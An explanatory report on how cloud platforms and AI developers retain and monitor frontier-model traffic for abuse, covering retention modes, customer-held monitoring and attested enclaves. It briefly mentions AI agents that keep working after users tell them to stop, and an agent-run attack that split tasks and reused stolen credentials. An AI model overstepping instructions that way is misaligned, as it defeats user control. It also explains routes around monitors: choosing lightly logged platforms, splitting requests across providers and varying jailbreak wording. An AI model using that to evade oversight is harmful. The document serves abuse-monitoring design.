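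The mode sets only the maximum that can be stored, because each model has its own minimum requirement. According to the October version of AWS's documentation, AWS stores nothing from Claude Opus 4.8 even in a project set to `aws_review`. Bedrock rejects a request if the customer's mode is too strict for the model. Fable 5 traffic therefore cannot be stored unless someone at the customer has changed the setting, and administrators can forbid staff from changing it.

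The `store=false` option in requests to the Responses endpoint can mislead customers. Under the `default` setting, AWS may still keep the text for safety review, in a place where the customer cannot retrieve it. Only the `none` setting guarantees that AWS stores nothing.

### June: prompts leave AWS for Anthropic

When Fable 5 launched on 9 June, it accepted only `provider_data_share`. AWS had no on-screen control for this, so customers had to opt in through its API. AWS warned them that "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary" (quoted in InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*, 2026).

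Until then, Anthropic had no access to what customers did with Claude on Bedrock. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* still stated this on 12 June, three days after the launch. By 27 July, Anthropic had added Section F, in which customers agree that Anthropic may retain and review their covered-model traffic, including traffic sent through a cloud platform. Section F overrides any ZDR promise Anthropic has made to the customer.

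It is unclear how much content Anthropic received from Bedrock, because Fable 5 was offline from 12 June to 1 July. In July, Anthropic's help page already described data retained on Bedrock as staying in AWS, which contradicts AWS's June documentation. AWS may have changed the arrangement before announcing it, or one of the two companies may have described it wrongly.

### The complaint about the closed boundary

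Many companies had chosen Bedrock because the model developers never saw their data. According to InfoQ, this guarantee had helped Bedrock pass customers' procurement and legal reviews. Chris Farris, a researcher at the cloud security firm Securosis, argued that Bedrock's whole value was its neutral position between customers and developers, and wrote that "the broker is now a passthrough".

Sharing also created legal work for customers, because Anthropic became a sub-processor (another firm that handles their data). They had to amend their data protection agreements and check the legal basis for every use of the model. US law requires healthcare companies to have an agreement with firms that handle their patient data, and a company might have one with AWS but not with Anthropic. One German user wrote on Reddit that the change would be "a deal breaker".

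Farris also raised the CLOUD Act as a concern for European customers, because it lets US authorities demand data from US companies even if the data is stored abroad. AWS is a US company too, so the law already applied to anything it held, but under `none` it held no prompts to hand over.

Farris also criticised AWS for giving security teams no advance notice of the launch and for explaining how to block sharing across an organisation only in a subsection of its documentation. InfoQ noted that AWS recorded changes to the retention mode under a different source name from ordinary Bedrock activity, so a company's existing alarms could miss an employee opting the whole account in.

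The complaint is somewhat overstated. AWS shared data only from the new models and only after the customer had opted in, so customers who did nothing kept the old boundary. AWS also published advice on putting Fable 5 in a separate project so that other work could stay under zero retention. But a company could no longer use the strongest model and keep the old boundary for that work.

Sharing records had two advantages. Anthropic applied the same requirement on every platform, so attackers could not avoid data storage by choosing Bedrock. Its investigators could also compare Bedrock traffic with activity on Anthropic's own API, which AWS cannot do.

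### September: AWS keeps and reviews the traffic

Anthropic's next covered model, Claude Fable 5.1, became available on Bedrock on 1 September with different terms. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, AWS told customers to set `aws_review`. AWS keeps their prompts and answers for up to 30 days, Amazon staff do any human review, and Anthropic does not receive the content.

By October, AWS had applied the same terms to Fable 5. Customers who had chosen `provider_data_share` in June did not have to switch, because the older mode is more permissive and still satisfies the requirement, but AWS recommends that they do. Bedrock "does not share your content with model providers today", but that statement covers only current practice, and customers who keep the old setting have still given permission for sharing.

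AWS runs automated checks on all the stored traffic, and its staff may review what a classifier flags, although it is unclear how much they actually review. AWS gave no reason for the new arrangement in its post. The arrangement addressed much of Farris's objection, but it did not help customers whose documents no outsider may read, because Amazon employees could now read them instead of Anthropic employees.

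If AWS processes a request in another region, it stores the text there, which can surprise customers. At launch, Bedrock offered Fable 5.1 through two routing options, one within the United States and one worldwide. A European customer who used the worldwide option might have a month of prompts stored outside Europe.

In its launch notice, AWS also offered Fable 5.1 through Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic holds the retained data. Eligible customers could temporarily avoid retention on both services under a programme intended to let customers hold the monitoring data themselves.

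### OpenAI's models on Bedrock

AWS stores much less traffic from OpenAI's models. It says it keeps only the traffic that a classifier flags, for up to 30 days, and analyses that traffic with automated tools. AWS mentions staff review for Fable 5 and 5.1 but not for OpenAI's models. Eligible customers can ask for full ZDR, under which AWS does not keep the flagged traffic either.

This protects honest customers better than storing everything, but the log contains only the requests that the classifier flags. If an attacker sends 20 requests and the classifier has an independent 5% chance of flagging each one, AWS stores one of them on average. There is a 36% chance that it stores none and only a 26% chance that it stores at least two, the minimum needed for a comparison. Under the Fable rule, AWS would have all 20.

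A larger attack would leave more traces, but the classifier might flag almost nothing if the attacker splits the work into tasks that look harmless, as the espionage group GTG-1002 did in 2025. The approach works better against a user who repeatedly asks for obviously forbidden help.

### Google's Advanced AI Safety Addendum

Google requires customers to accept extra terms before using the models it calls "Advanced AI". These include all versions of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, and the GPT models that OpenAI calls Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. Google stores every prompt sent to these models, and every answer, for up to 30 days. It has separate rules for its own frontier models.

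Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* applies to one project at a time. By accepting it, the customer instructs Google to store the text outside the customer's account and to check it with automated tools or, where necessary, human reviewers. Google may also combine data for this purpose. Under the 27 May version, dated about two weeks before Fable 5's launch, Google could keep the text for up to 60 days. By 30 July, Google had cut the limit to 30 days.

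Under the addendum, even companies whose Master Agreement exempts them from ordinary prompt logging apparently need a separate exemption for Advanced AI, which Google Cloud grants only if the model's developer approves. Customers also cannot use their own encryption keys to block Google's access to these logs.

If Google's classifiers flag a prompt, authorised employees may read it and ask the customer about it. Google may suspend or end the customer's access if the customer doesn't fix the problem, or if the abuse is severe or recurs.

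Google therefore has more evidence than AWS about misuse of an OpenAI model that both companies sell. An attacker who knows the terms could choose Bedrock, where a request that looks harmless leaves no stored copy. Anthropic's rule prevents customers without an exemption from making this kind of choice for Fable.

### Whether Anthropic receives Google's logs

Google and Anthropic have published conflicting accounts of what happens to Fable 5 traffic on Google's platform. Anthropic wrote in the 23 October version of its help page that the retained data "stays in GCP", Google's cloud. On 23 November, Google still told customers that they had to share the data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring.

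Google Cloud gave a much more detailed account in a July guide. A project administrator names Anthropic as the recipient of a model's logs, and Google then sends prompts and answers to Anthropic's trust and safety team in real time, in a form the customer can't tamper with. On 27 October, Google Cloud still listed this setup as a step for enabling Fable 5 and cited Section F of Anthropic's terms as the reason.

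Section F doesn't settle the matter, because it also permits Anthropic to review Bedrock traffic, and AWS says it sends Anthropic none. Anthropic may mean only that Google's stored copy remains in Google's cloud, even if Anthropic receives another copy or reads the text there. Anthropic and Google may also have agreed on new terms that are not yet in Google's documentation. The two accounts still conflicted in late autumn. Google's is more convincing because customers must follow those steps to turn on the model, so anyone with confidential data should assume that Anthropic can read what they send to the model.

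Google blocks this sharing by default in projects that use VPC Service Controls, a feature that stops data from leaving a defined perimeter. Customers have to file a support request to open the perimeter for Anthropic, so Fable 5 may have been hardest to turn on for some of Google's most cautious customers.

It is unclear whether OpenAI receives any data about the use of its models. In July, Google's list of developers that could receive logs included only Anthropic. By November, Google wrote that "Google and Model Providers" used automated tools on the logged data, but it did not name the developers or explain where the tools ran.

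### Microsoft Foundry

Microsoft's catalogue of AI models, Foundry, offers both OpenAI's models and Claude. Microsoft keeps the records for OpenAI's models, while Anthropic keeps those for Claude, even though Microsoft provides the platform and the billing.

According to an answer on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, Anthropic also runs Claude on infrastructure it manages, and Azure OpenAI's zero data retention promises do not cover Claude. This answer is weaker evidence than a contract, but it is consistent with Anthropic's terms, which name only Amazon and Google as companies that host Claude for it.

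A company that has arranged ZDR for OpenAI's models on Azure could therefore wrongly assume that the setting covers everything in the catalogue. Foundry is the simplest of the three platforms for enforcement because Anthropic holds a customer's Claude traffic both there and on its own API, and can compare the two.

The table shows the standard terms, without exemptions:

| Platform and model | What is logged | Who stores it | Who reviews it | Does the developer receive it? | Who can suspend the customer |
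|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock, Fable 5 in June 2026 | All traffic, 30 days | Anthropic, according to AWS in June | Anthropic | Yes, according to AWS in June | AWS |
| Bedrock, Fable 5 and 5.1 in autumn 2026 | All traffic, up to 30 days | AWS | AWS's automated tools; AWS staff for flagged traffic | No | AWS |
| Bedrock, OpenAI's models except four open-weight ones | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | AWS | AWS's automated tools | No | AWS |
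| Google Cloud, Fable and Mythos (Google-managed) | All traffic, up to 30 days | Google | Automated tools; Google staff for flagged traffic; Anthropic, according to Google | Google says yes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5; Anthropic says the data stays with Google | Google |
| Google Cloud, OpenAI's Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna | All traffic, up to 30 days | Google | Automated tools; Google staff for flagged traffic | Unclear | Google |
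| Microsoft Foundry, Claude covered models | All traffic, at least 30 days | Anthropic | Anthropic | Yes | Anthropic; Microsoft controls the Azure account |

### What a single platform cannot see

Even if every platform keeps a full log, no single log contains all the requests of an attacker who uses several platforms. In the earlier invented example, each suspicious request doubled the odds that an account was malicious, and 20 of them brought the odds to about 10 to 1. Suppose the attacker now sends seven of those requests through Bedrock, seven through Google Cloud and six through Anthropic's own API.

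| Who compares the requests | Requests seen | Odds of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| AWS alone | 7 | About 1 to 780 |
| Google alone | 7 | About 1 to 780 |
| Anthropic, API only | 6 | About 1 to 1,560 |
| Anthropic, with Google's logs | 13 | About 1 to 12 |
| Anthropic, with logs from both clouds | 20 | About 10 to 1 |

Even if all three companies stored every word for 30 days, they might still have no reason to suspend anyone. This is the best argument for the arrangement AWS announced in June, but the arrangement could still fail because Anthropic would have to link three accounts with different names and payment details.

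AWS and Google run models from several developers, so unlike the developers, they could notice a customer who uses Claude to plan an attack and an OpenAI model to write the malware. Google logs the customer's use of both models in full, while AWS would have a record of the OpenAI use only if a classifier had flagged it.

On Bedrock, Anthropic also depends on AWS to apply its usage policy. AWS decides whether a suspicious conversation breaks Anthropic's rules, and Anthropic can't check the cases that AWS misses. AWS has a conflict of interest because it earns money from the customers it would have to suspend, though Anthropic has the same conflict on its own API.

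Anthropic still decides which Bedrock customers may use its covered models without retention, and it can require human review as a condition of supplying a model. On 12 June, it asked AWS to revoke all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and AWS announced this the same day. Suspending a single abusive customer is harder because Anthropic must first learn that the customer exists.

### Warnings between companies

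Companies that keep separate logs can partly compensate by warning each other about attackers. Anthropic says it has done this with cloud providers and other AI developers since the distillation campaigns. An IP address, web domain or payment detail can help another company find the same attacker without either company sharing prompts.

AWS's promise not to share data with developers covers prompts and answers. Its wording would not stop AWS from telling Anthropic that it had suspended a customer for attempted hacking, though other contracts or privacy laws might. Anthropic could then look for the same organisation on its own API.

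But nobody can send a warning until someone recognises the misuse. In the example above, none of the three companies has enough evidence to suspect the attacker, so none would send one. Warnings can also arrive too late. If AWS identifies an attacker six weeks after the attack, Google will already have deleted its ordinary logs from that period.

### Gateways, resellers and customers' own products

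Even a platform that stores everything may be able to identify only its direct customer, which can be several companies removed from the user. Suppose the software company sends its coding assistant's requests through a gateway, which forwards them to Bedrock. If the gateway uses its own AWS account, AWS sees the gateway's operator as its customer. The operator can identify the software company, but only the software company can identify the bank's engineer.

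If 10,000 people use the gateway and each asks one innocent security question a month, an attacker's 20 questions make up about 0.2% of the total. AWS can't tell which ones belong together unless the gateway passes on an identifier or the text reveals it. If AWS suspends the account, all 10,000 people lose access. A gateway can also split one user's requests between clouds, for example when one is overloaded, which can have the same effect as deliberate evasion.

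Google's contracts require a reseller that supplies Advanced AI to customers who are not on Google's own terms to impose equivalent obligations on them. The reseller must also give Google the right to enforce those obligations directly. Google can then act against a company it never signed a contract with, provided it learns which company broke the rules.

Google also requires direct customers who buy Fable 5 on its standard online terms to answer questions in advance about their company and intended use. The answers might help Google spot an implausible applicant, but a reseller can describe its business truthfully without knowing what its customers will do.

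According to Anthropic, the makers of certain products built on Claude may also offer zero data retention for Fable models to their own eligible business customers, on terms agreed with Anthropic. The software company could then promise the bank that nobody would store its files. Anthropic's usage policy and real-time classifiers would still apply.

Google Cloud advises customers who use Claude to keep 30 days of logs so that they can trace misuse by their users. These logs are stored in the customer's own database, separately from Google's abuse monitoring. They record the request, the answer and the time but have no dedicated field for the end user, so the customer has to match them with its login records to identify a user.

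Customers can save money by logging only a sample. If an attacker sends 20 requests, a 10% sample will contain two of them on average, and there is a 12% chance that it will contain none. Sampling is good enough for measuring how people use a product, but a company that wants to investigate abuse needs to log everything.

### Models that run on private machines

AWS exempts four open-weight OpenAI models from its storage rule: gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b and two "Safeguard" versions. AWS gives no reason for the exemption. Storing their traffic would achieve little, because an attacker who wanted to avoid the logs could download the same model and run it on their own machine.

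When someone downloads a model, the same person is the end user, the customer and the operator. No outside company receives the prompts, so retention rules and identity checks have no effect. The user can also remove any filter that came with the model and retrain the model to refuse less.

A company that runs a downloaded model for its employees can still log their requests and enforce its own rules. These controls help against a careless or dishonest employee, but not when the attacker owns the machine. The model's developer might learn about an attack from the victim or the police, but it has no account to close and cannot take back the copies that people have downloaded. OpenAI therefore has to decide which capabilities are safe to release before it publishes an open-weight model.

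## August to December 2026: monitoring data that the customer holds

In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a way to search a customer's recent traffic for misuse without keeping that traffic themselves. The customer stores the prompts and answers, the developer's software scans them and reports suspicious patterns, and the customer's staff investigate those patterns. The developer's staff get a short safety signal that does not include the prompts or answers.

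OpenAI previewed its system, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September for customers who wanted its Fable models but could not accept the June retention rule. Google has a different design for one of its models.

### Private Safety Processing

Private Safety Processing works alongside the real-time classifiers that OpenAI already runs under ZDR. Suppose the software company from the earlier example has ZDR and sets up Private Safety Processing. When the bank's engineer sends a question, the classifiers score it in isolation. The prompt and answer then stay in encrypted storage that the software company controls, and OpenAI's automated systems compare them with related requests.

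If those systems find a risk, OpenAI learns only the category of activity and its severity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the account. The software company gets the full alert and can look up the conversation in its own records. If it thinks OpenAI has made a mistake, it can send the text of the conversation with its appeal.

OpenAI also wants the system to detect AI agents that overstep their instructions, for example by continuing to work after the user has told them to stop. A request from such an agent may look normal if the user's order to stop was in an earlier request.

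How much the system can detect depends on which requests OpenAI treats as related. If the system compares one user's requests, it can detect a plan spread over a week, but it will miss an attacker who opens accounts with several of OpenAI's customers, because each customer stores its own text. OpenAI mentions coordination across accounts as a risk. It may be able to link accounts through metadata or through the signals, which it receives from all its customers.

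OpenAI was also developing a version that stores the text on OpenAI's infrastructure, encrypted with keys the customer controls. This would suit a customer that doesn't want to run the storage. OpenAI's exception for child abuse images applies to both versions. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, the system does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans, which never had ZDR.

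OpenAI planned to start the rollout in September. By 23 November, its documentation listed "ZDR with Private Safety Processing" as a setting that required customers to configure their own storage. The documentation referred customers to a separate guide and a white paper for the technical details.

### OpenAI's three retention categories

The same documentation describes two other categories, for customers who have ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring but can no longer use it with a particular model. OpenAI can withdraw either exemption from specific customers after notifying them in writing.

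| Category | When it applies | What OpenAI may keep | Who at OpenAI may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZDR with Private Safety Processing | The customer has ZDR and sets up its own storage | No prompts or answers, apart from ZDR's usual exceptions | Automated systems only |
| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | OpenAI has withdrawn the exemption for a model | Prompts and answers, in encrypted logs on infrastructure that OpenAI manages | Automated systems; staff only if the law requires it |
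| Safety Retention | OpenAI has withdrawn the exemption because this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity" | Content that its classifiers flag as a possible violation | Staff |

Under Private Retention, which OpenAI used to call "Eyes Off", OpenAI has the text but its staff promise not to look at it. The documentation says that OpenAI encrypts these logs but doesn't say who holds the keys, so Private Retention may not be the version with customer-controlled keys that OpenAI promised in August.

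OpenAI may also keep less than a full log under Private Retention. In its notes on the Decisions endpoint, which follows the same policy as the Responses endpoint, it says it may retain "flagged content and a sample of requests". A sample is better for privacy than a full log but much worse for finding connected requests. If OpenAI picked one request in ten at random, it would have only a 1% chance of keeping both requests in a two-part plan that no classifier had flagged. It could avoid this by sampling whole accounts or conversations.

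Safety Retention lets investigators read the text of a suspicious request, which they can't do under ZDR. It applies only to customers whom OpenAI has singled out, so a hospital with no record of trouble keeps its ZDR. But OpenAI has to notify the customer first. If the customer is the attacker, the notice gives it a chance to stop or move to another provider. Safety Retention should work better when the customer is honest and one of its users is the attacker, as long as the customer doesn't pass the notice on. In either case, OpenAI can only collect evidence from after the notice.

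Private Retention and Safety Retention are available only on the Responses, Chat Completions and Decisions endpoints. ZDR also covers other endpoints, such as those for embeddings, transcription and image generation. Healthcare customers with the necessary agreement can still send patient data under Private Retention and Safety Retention, even though OpenAI may store it.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

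Anthropic opened EFS to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November. These customers must still keep prompts and answers from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for 30 days, but they can now keep them in their own cloud accounts. Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that the provider transfers each prompt and answer to the customer's storage and promptly deletes its temporary copy.

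Anthropic's monitoring software then looks for patterns across requests. In *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, Pogorelec (2026) cites an operation that Anthropic described in September, which targeted roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent gave parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Checking each request on its own would reveal only the separate parts, but software that can read the stored sessions might detect the same stolen password in several of them.

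When the software finds something, it creates a Safety Case, a report that contains the category of harm, the status of the case and the ID numbers of the flagged transcripts, but no prompts or answers. The customer's security team can collect the report from storage or through an API and send it to its existing system for security alerts. The team then opens the transcripts in its own storage, decides what happened and reports back to Anthropic. Abdullahi advises customers to assign people who can do this within seven calendar days.

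Anthropic's September announcement gave the impression that only the customer would be told about a flag. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) concluded that nobody at Anthropic would read the signal and that the customer would have to staff the alert queue. In November, Jon Turow, who leads Anthropic's safeguards for its most advanced models, said that Anthropic also gets an alert, as Metz reported for Bloomberg in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. Anthropic cannot open the related text, but it knows a case exists and can notice if the customer ignores it.

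#### Who runs the software

On Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude, the cloud company runs the monitoring and the data never leaves its environment. Anthropic supplies the software but does not operate the machines. On Claude Platform, its own API service, Anthropic apparently operates the monitoring.

The pricing suggests that the text may leave the customer's storage. Anthropic does not charge for EFS, but it told customers that their cloud provider would bill them for storage, reads, writes and egress, which is data leaving a cloud service or region. If Anthropic's software read everything in place, there would be little reason to warn customers about egress fees. Turow expects the cost to be "immaterial" compared with what customers already pay for cloud storage.

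#### Whose storage it is

If the software company from the earlier example used EFS, the bank engineer's suspicious file would be kept in the company's own storage, and its security team would read the file after it was flagged. The bank would still not have zero retention, because an outside firm would keep its file for 30 days. This is easier for the bank to accept than storage at Anthropic, because it already has a contract with the software company.

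EFS improves the evidence about stolen API keys. Under ordinary ZDR, a thief who sends requests directly to the developer leaves no copy with the customer. With EFS, the provider writes every request made with the key into the customer's storage, including the thief's. The customer can then read what the thief asked for, and the monitoring can look for behaviour that doesn't fit the account.

#### How far back the monitoring looks

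Anthropic says the software analyses a "rolling window" of traffic but has not published the window's length. Customers must keep 30 days of data, but the software may not compare all of it. Metz mentions "occasional 15-minute scans", which could mean that each scan takes 15 minutes or that it covers 15 minutes of traffic.

A longer window lets the software gather much more evidence of misuse. In the earlier invented example, each suspicious request doubled the odds that an account was malicious. If an attacker sends one such request every two days, a 30-day window contains 15 of them, and the odds of misuse reach about 1 to 3. A seven-day window contains at most four, which gives odds of about 1 to 6,250, and a 15-minute window never contains more than one. The software could get around this limit without rereading old text by carrying a score or summary forward from one scan to the next.

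#### What EFS leaves out

The beta does not cover files uploaded through the Files API, batch job results, code-execution containers or session data from Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for running agents. Customers also cannot use it in workspaces configured for US health privacy law. The gap for Managed Agents is significant because long-running agents are among the strongest reasons for monitoring across requests.

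Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options, and each customer turns on the ones it needs. A company that objects only to Anthropic's staff reading its prompts could choose automated review and let Anthropic store the data.

Until EFS is ready for them, eligible customers can use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with ordinary ZDR. Anthropic limits this to the customer's internal business applications, except for certain products that may offer the option to their own customers, and can withdraw it in response to misuse. In June, Anthropic said it required retention so that it could analyse stored text across requests. Since September, it has run its strongest generally available models for some organisations without that analysis. The restriction to internal use keeps most outsiders from using the models this way, but it doesn't help much if someone steals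 one of those organisations' keys.

It is also unclear how EFS fits with an older exception to ZDR. Anthropic's Claude Code page *Zero data retention* still allows the company to keep flagged sessions for up to two years. According to Pogorelec, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies under EFS once the text is in the customer's storage. If this also applies to text flagged by the real-time classifiers, a customer with EFS gets more privacy than one with ordinary ZDR.

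### Google's rules for its own frontier models

Google's "Google Frontier Models" category contained only Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) in November. The name suggests a version of Google's strongest model that refuses fewer security requests. Google Cloud may log prompts and answers for this model and keep them for up to 30 days "inside the customer's environment", at no charge.

Customers can't encrypt these logs with their own keys. Google has no contractual right to let its staff read the logs of customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, so it describes the logs as meeting ZDR standards, although the text stays on disk for a month. But Google's employees may read prompts from customers on its standard online terms after a classifier flags them.

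Google analyses the logs by turning the text into "anonymized shingles". In computer science, shingles are short, overlapping runs of consecutive words or characters. The ten-word prompt "write a script that copies saved passwords from this browser" contains eight three-word shingles, beginning with "write a script", "a script that" and "script that copies". If an attacker changes "script" to "program", three shingles change and five stay the same. The two prompts then share five of their 11 distinct shingles, or 45%. Two unrelated prompts of that length would usually share none.

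A program can make this comparison using hashes of the shingles, so it doesn't need the readable prompts. It works well for finding someone who sends hundreds of slight variations of a jailbreak, or many accounts that use the same template to copy a model. It is much less useful against an attack split into different tasks, because a request to scan a network and a request to sort stolen files have few phrases in common.

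Hashing shingles does not make them fully anonymous. Someone who knows the method can hash common three-word phrases and look for matches, as they could with hashed e-mail addresses. Google does not disclose how long its shingles are or how it anonymises them. Its rules don't mention alerting the customer, so Google may be the only party that learns about a suspicious pattern.

### What was available in late November 2026

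| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Private Safety Processing with storage at the customer | Documented setting for customers with ZDR |
| Private Safety Processing with storage at OpenAI and customer-controlled keys | In development in August; later documentation describes encrypted storage at OpenAI but not who holds the keys |
| Private Retention and Safety Retention | Documented; OpenAI applies them to specific customers |
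| Private inference at OpenAI, which would hide text from the company during processing | Alpha testing |
| EFS on Claude Platform, Claude Platform on AWS, Bedrock and Google-managed Claude | Public beta for eligible customers |
| EFS on Microsoft Foundry | Promised |
| EFS storage in Amazon S3 and Google Cloud Storage | Available in the beta, depending on the platform |
| EFS storage in Azure Blob Storage | Announced in September, but not among the beta's storage options |
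| Google's logs in the customer's environment | In force for one model |

Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe tested EFS before the beta, and Anthropic says more than 100 customers helped design it. Their comments in Anthropic's announcement are mostly about who holds the data. They don't show how many attacks the monitoring catches or how many false alarms it sends.

### What it means to hold the key

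To read text encrypted under a key that the customer holds, OpenAI's monitoring software needs permission to use that key. OpenAI's *EKM Technical FAQ* explains how this permission works in Enterprise Key Management, a separate product for encrypting data that OpenAI stores. OpenAI hasn't said that Private Safety Processing uses the same design.

Enterprise Key Management uses two layers of keys, a common method called envelope encryption. OpenAI generates a data key and encrypts the text with it. The customer's key service then encrypts the data key with a master key that never leaves the service, and OpenAI stores the encrypted data key. To read the text again, OpenAI needs the customer's key service to decrypt the data key.

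The customer sets this up by giving OpenAI a role in its cloud account with permission to encrypt and decrypt. The key service then processes OpenAI's requests automatically, because it would be impractical for the customer's staff to approve each one for a busy product.

The customer can still withdraw the permission, after which OpenAI's software can't decrypt any more data keys. It can also see when the software uses the master key. Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?* says that every operation Anthropic performs with the customer's key appears in the cloud provider's audit log.

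But the log records only that the software decrypted something, not whether it then scored the text and discarded it or sent a copy elsewhere. To check that, the customer needs to know which code was running.

### Trusted execution and attestation

On an ordinary server, the operating system and any administrator who controls it can read the memory of every program. In a trusted execution environment, special hardware in the processor sets aside a protected area, often called an enclave, and encrypts its memory with a key inside the chip. The program in the enclave can read its own data, but the administrator sees only encrypted memory.

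The customer also has to know that the right program is in the enclave, because a program designed to steal text would benefit from the same protection. Remote attestation is a way to prove this from a distance. Combined with a key service, it would work like this for monitoring software:

1. The developer publishes the monitoring program, or shows it to an auditor, and calculates a hash of it. Changing even one character of the program produces a different hash.
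2. The customer tells its key service to accept only that hash.
3. When the program starts in an enclave, the processor measures the code, producing its own hash, and signs the result with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the hash with the approved one.
5. If they match, the key service sends the decryption key in a form that only this enclave can open.
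6. The program reads the stored text, and only the safety signal leaves the enclave.

If the developer changed the program to export prompts, the hash would no longer match and the customer's service would not release the key. The customer therefore depends on a technical check instead of a promise about how staff will behave.

Attestation proves which code is running but doesn't show that the code is harmless. Publishing the detector's code could help attackers evade it, so an independent auditor might have to inspect the code privately and vouch for its hash. The customer would then have to trust both the auditor and the chip manufacturer, whose hardware may have flaws.

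Updates are another difficulty. When a developer changes its detector to catch a new kind of attack, every customer's key service has to accept a new hash before the new detector can read anything. Customers who review each version may run an outdated detector for weeks, while those who approve updates automatically have to trust the developer again. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, lists software updates among the unsolved problems, along with appeals, incidents and the question of whom each part of the system has to trust.

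Protected hardware is also somewhat slower, because it has to encrypt data as it moves in and out of protected memory. The delay matters more for the model than for the monitoring, because a user is waiting for the model's answer, while a scan of stored text can run a few minutes later. Large models also run on graphics processors, so those have to be inside the protected area too.

#### What each company has documented

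Tetali argues that encryption, confidential computing (the general term for this kind of protected processing) and remote attestation can give stronger guarantees than policy alone. In the talk, Tetali presents them as technologies to explore and does not say that Private Safety Processing uses them. In its August announcement, OpenAI mentions customer-controlled keys but not enclaves or attestation. Its November documentation leaves the explanation of the mechanism to the guide and the white paper.

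Anthropic's announcement of EFS describes customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and audit logging, but doesn't mention enclaves or attestation. On Bedrock and Google Cloud, EFS instead divides the work between companies, with Anthropic writing the monitoring software and the cloud company running it. Google's rules for its frontier model rely on where the logs are stored and the limits in its contract.

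OpenAI's private inference would go furthest. According to Metz, it would hide prompts and answers from OpenAI even while its technology processes them. The model still needs readable text, so OpenAI would presumably run it in protected hardware. Any safety classifiers would have to run there too, or OpenAI would lose the real-time blocking it has kept under every form of ZDR so far.

### Whether the company could still obtain the text

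The main objection to all these systems is that software written by the developer still reads the data. OpenAI says that its "personnel" cannot access the content. Under EFS, according to Pogorelec, only automated monitoring systems have access on the provider's side. Neither promise rules out that the company could get the text if it decided to.

For example, OpenAI could change its monitoring software to also export certain prompts, either secretly or because a court or government ordered it to. The customer's key service would keep approving the decryption requests, since they would come from the same role as before. Even without changing the monitoring software, OpenAI could copy each request when it first arrives, because the request must be readable for the model to process it. Encrypting the stored copy doesn't prevent this.

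The table compares how the available and proposed controls would deal with these possibilities.

| What might happen | Customer-held keys | Attested monitoring as well | Attested model servers as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the stored files | Thief cannot read them without access to the keys | Same | Same |
| A curious employee tries to read stored text | Blocked, unless the employee can misuse the software's permission | Blocked if the approved program has no way to display text | Same |
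| The developer changes the monitoring to export text | Not blocked | Key service refuses the changed program | Same |
| The developer copies requests as the model answers them | Not blocked | Not blocked | Blocked if the approved program makes no copies |

Secret changes are harder to make on Bedrock because two companies are involved. Anthropic could write software that exported prompts, but AWS runs the software and controls what leaves its environment, so AWS would have to miss the extra traffic or agree to it. The customer still has to trust AWS with the text, because AWS processes the requests and could copy them.

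A narrow safety signal also limits what dishonest software can pass on without a separate connection. Suppose a signal can have one of 20 categories and one of five severities, which makes 100 possible messages, or about 6.6 bits. A random 12-character password of letters and digits contains about 71 bits, so the software would need 11 false signals to reveal it. If the customer gets an alert for each signal, as in Private Safety Processing, it would see 11 alerts that matched no suspicious activity. Copying a whole document this way would be too slow to be practical. A signal that included an AI-written summary of the case would be much easier to abuse.

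The objection is correct, but it also applies to ordinary ZDR. A ZDR customer has always sent readable text to the developer and trusted the developer to discard it. The new systems add a month of stored traffic and a standing permission for software to read it. When the customer stores the traffic, the extra risk is fairly small compared with the risk it already takes in trusting the developer. Private Retention adds more risk, because OpenAI holds the stored copy.

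How much the difference matters depends on why the customer wanted ZDR. A drug company may only need to ensure that no unauthorised person reads its safety reports, and automated monitoring can meet that need. A company that fears lawsuits between OpenAI and other parties also benefits if it keeps the text itself, because OpenAI then has no stored copy to preserve. But that company now holds 30 days of prompts it would not otherwise have had to keep, and its own opponents in court may ask for them. A government agency that worries about what the developer could be forced to do would need attested model servers, or a model it runs on its own machines.

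## Enforcing a policy on a flag without the content

By late 2026, a developer could learn that something looked wrong in a customer's account without being able to read what had happened. Even under ZDR, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy. Private Safety Processing and EFS add flags based on many requests, while the customer keeps the text. Someone still has to decide whether a flag is right and what to do about it, and the best person to decide depends on who is misusing the model.

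### Five abusers

The table assumes that the customer uses Private Safety Processing or EFS.

| Abuser | Who can investigate the flag | Who has reason to act | What the developer can do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief with a stolen key | The key's owner | The owner, strongly | Limit or suspend the account |
| Dishonest employee | The employer | The employer, in most cases | Limit the account, or the employee's own login if there is one |
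| End user of a customer's product | The customer | The customer, although the user may be paying it | Block the user's identifier, if the customer sends one |
| Malicious customer | The abuser | The developer and the platform operator | Suspend the customer, or withdraw ZDR and collect evidence from then on |
| AI agent exceeding its instructions | The customer that runs the agent | The customer and the developer | Restrict or correct the model |

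#### A thief with a stolen key

The owner of a stolen key wants to stop the thief, who is spending the owner's money and may be attacking its systems. According to Anthropic, EFS looks specifically for signs of stolen or leaked credentials. The owner can compare the flagged requests with its own server logs, and if its servers never sent those requests, someone else has the key.

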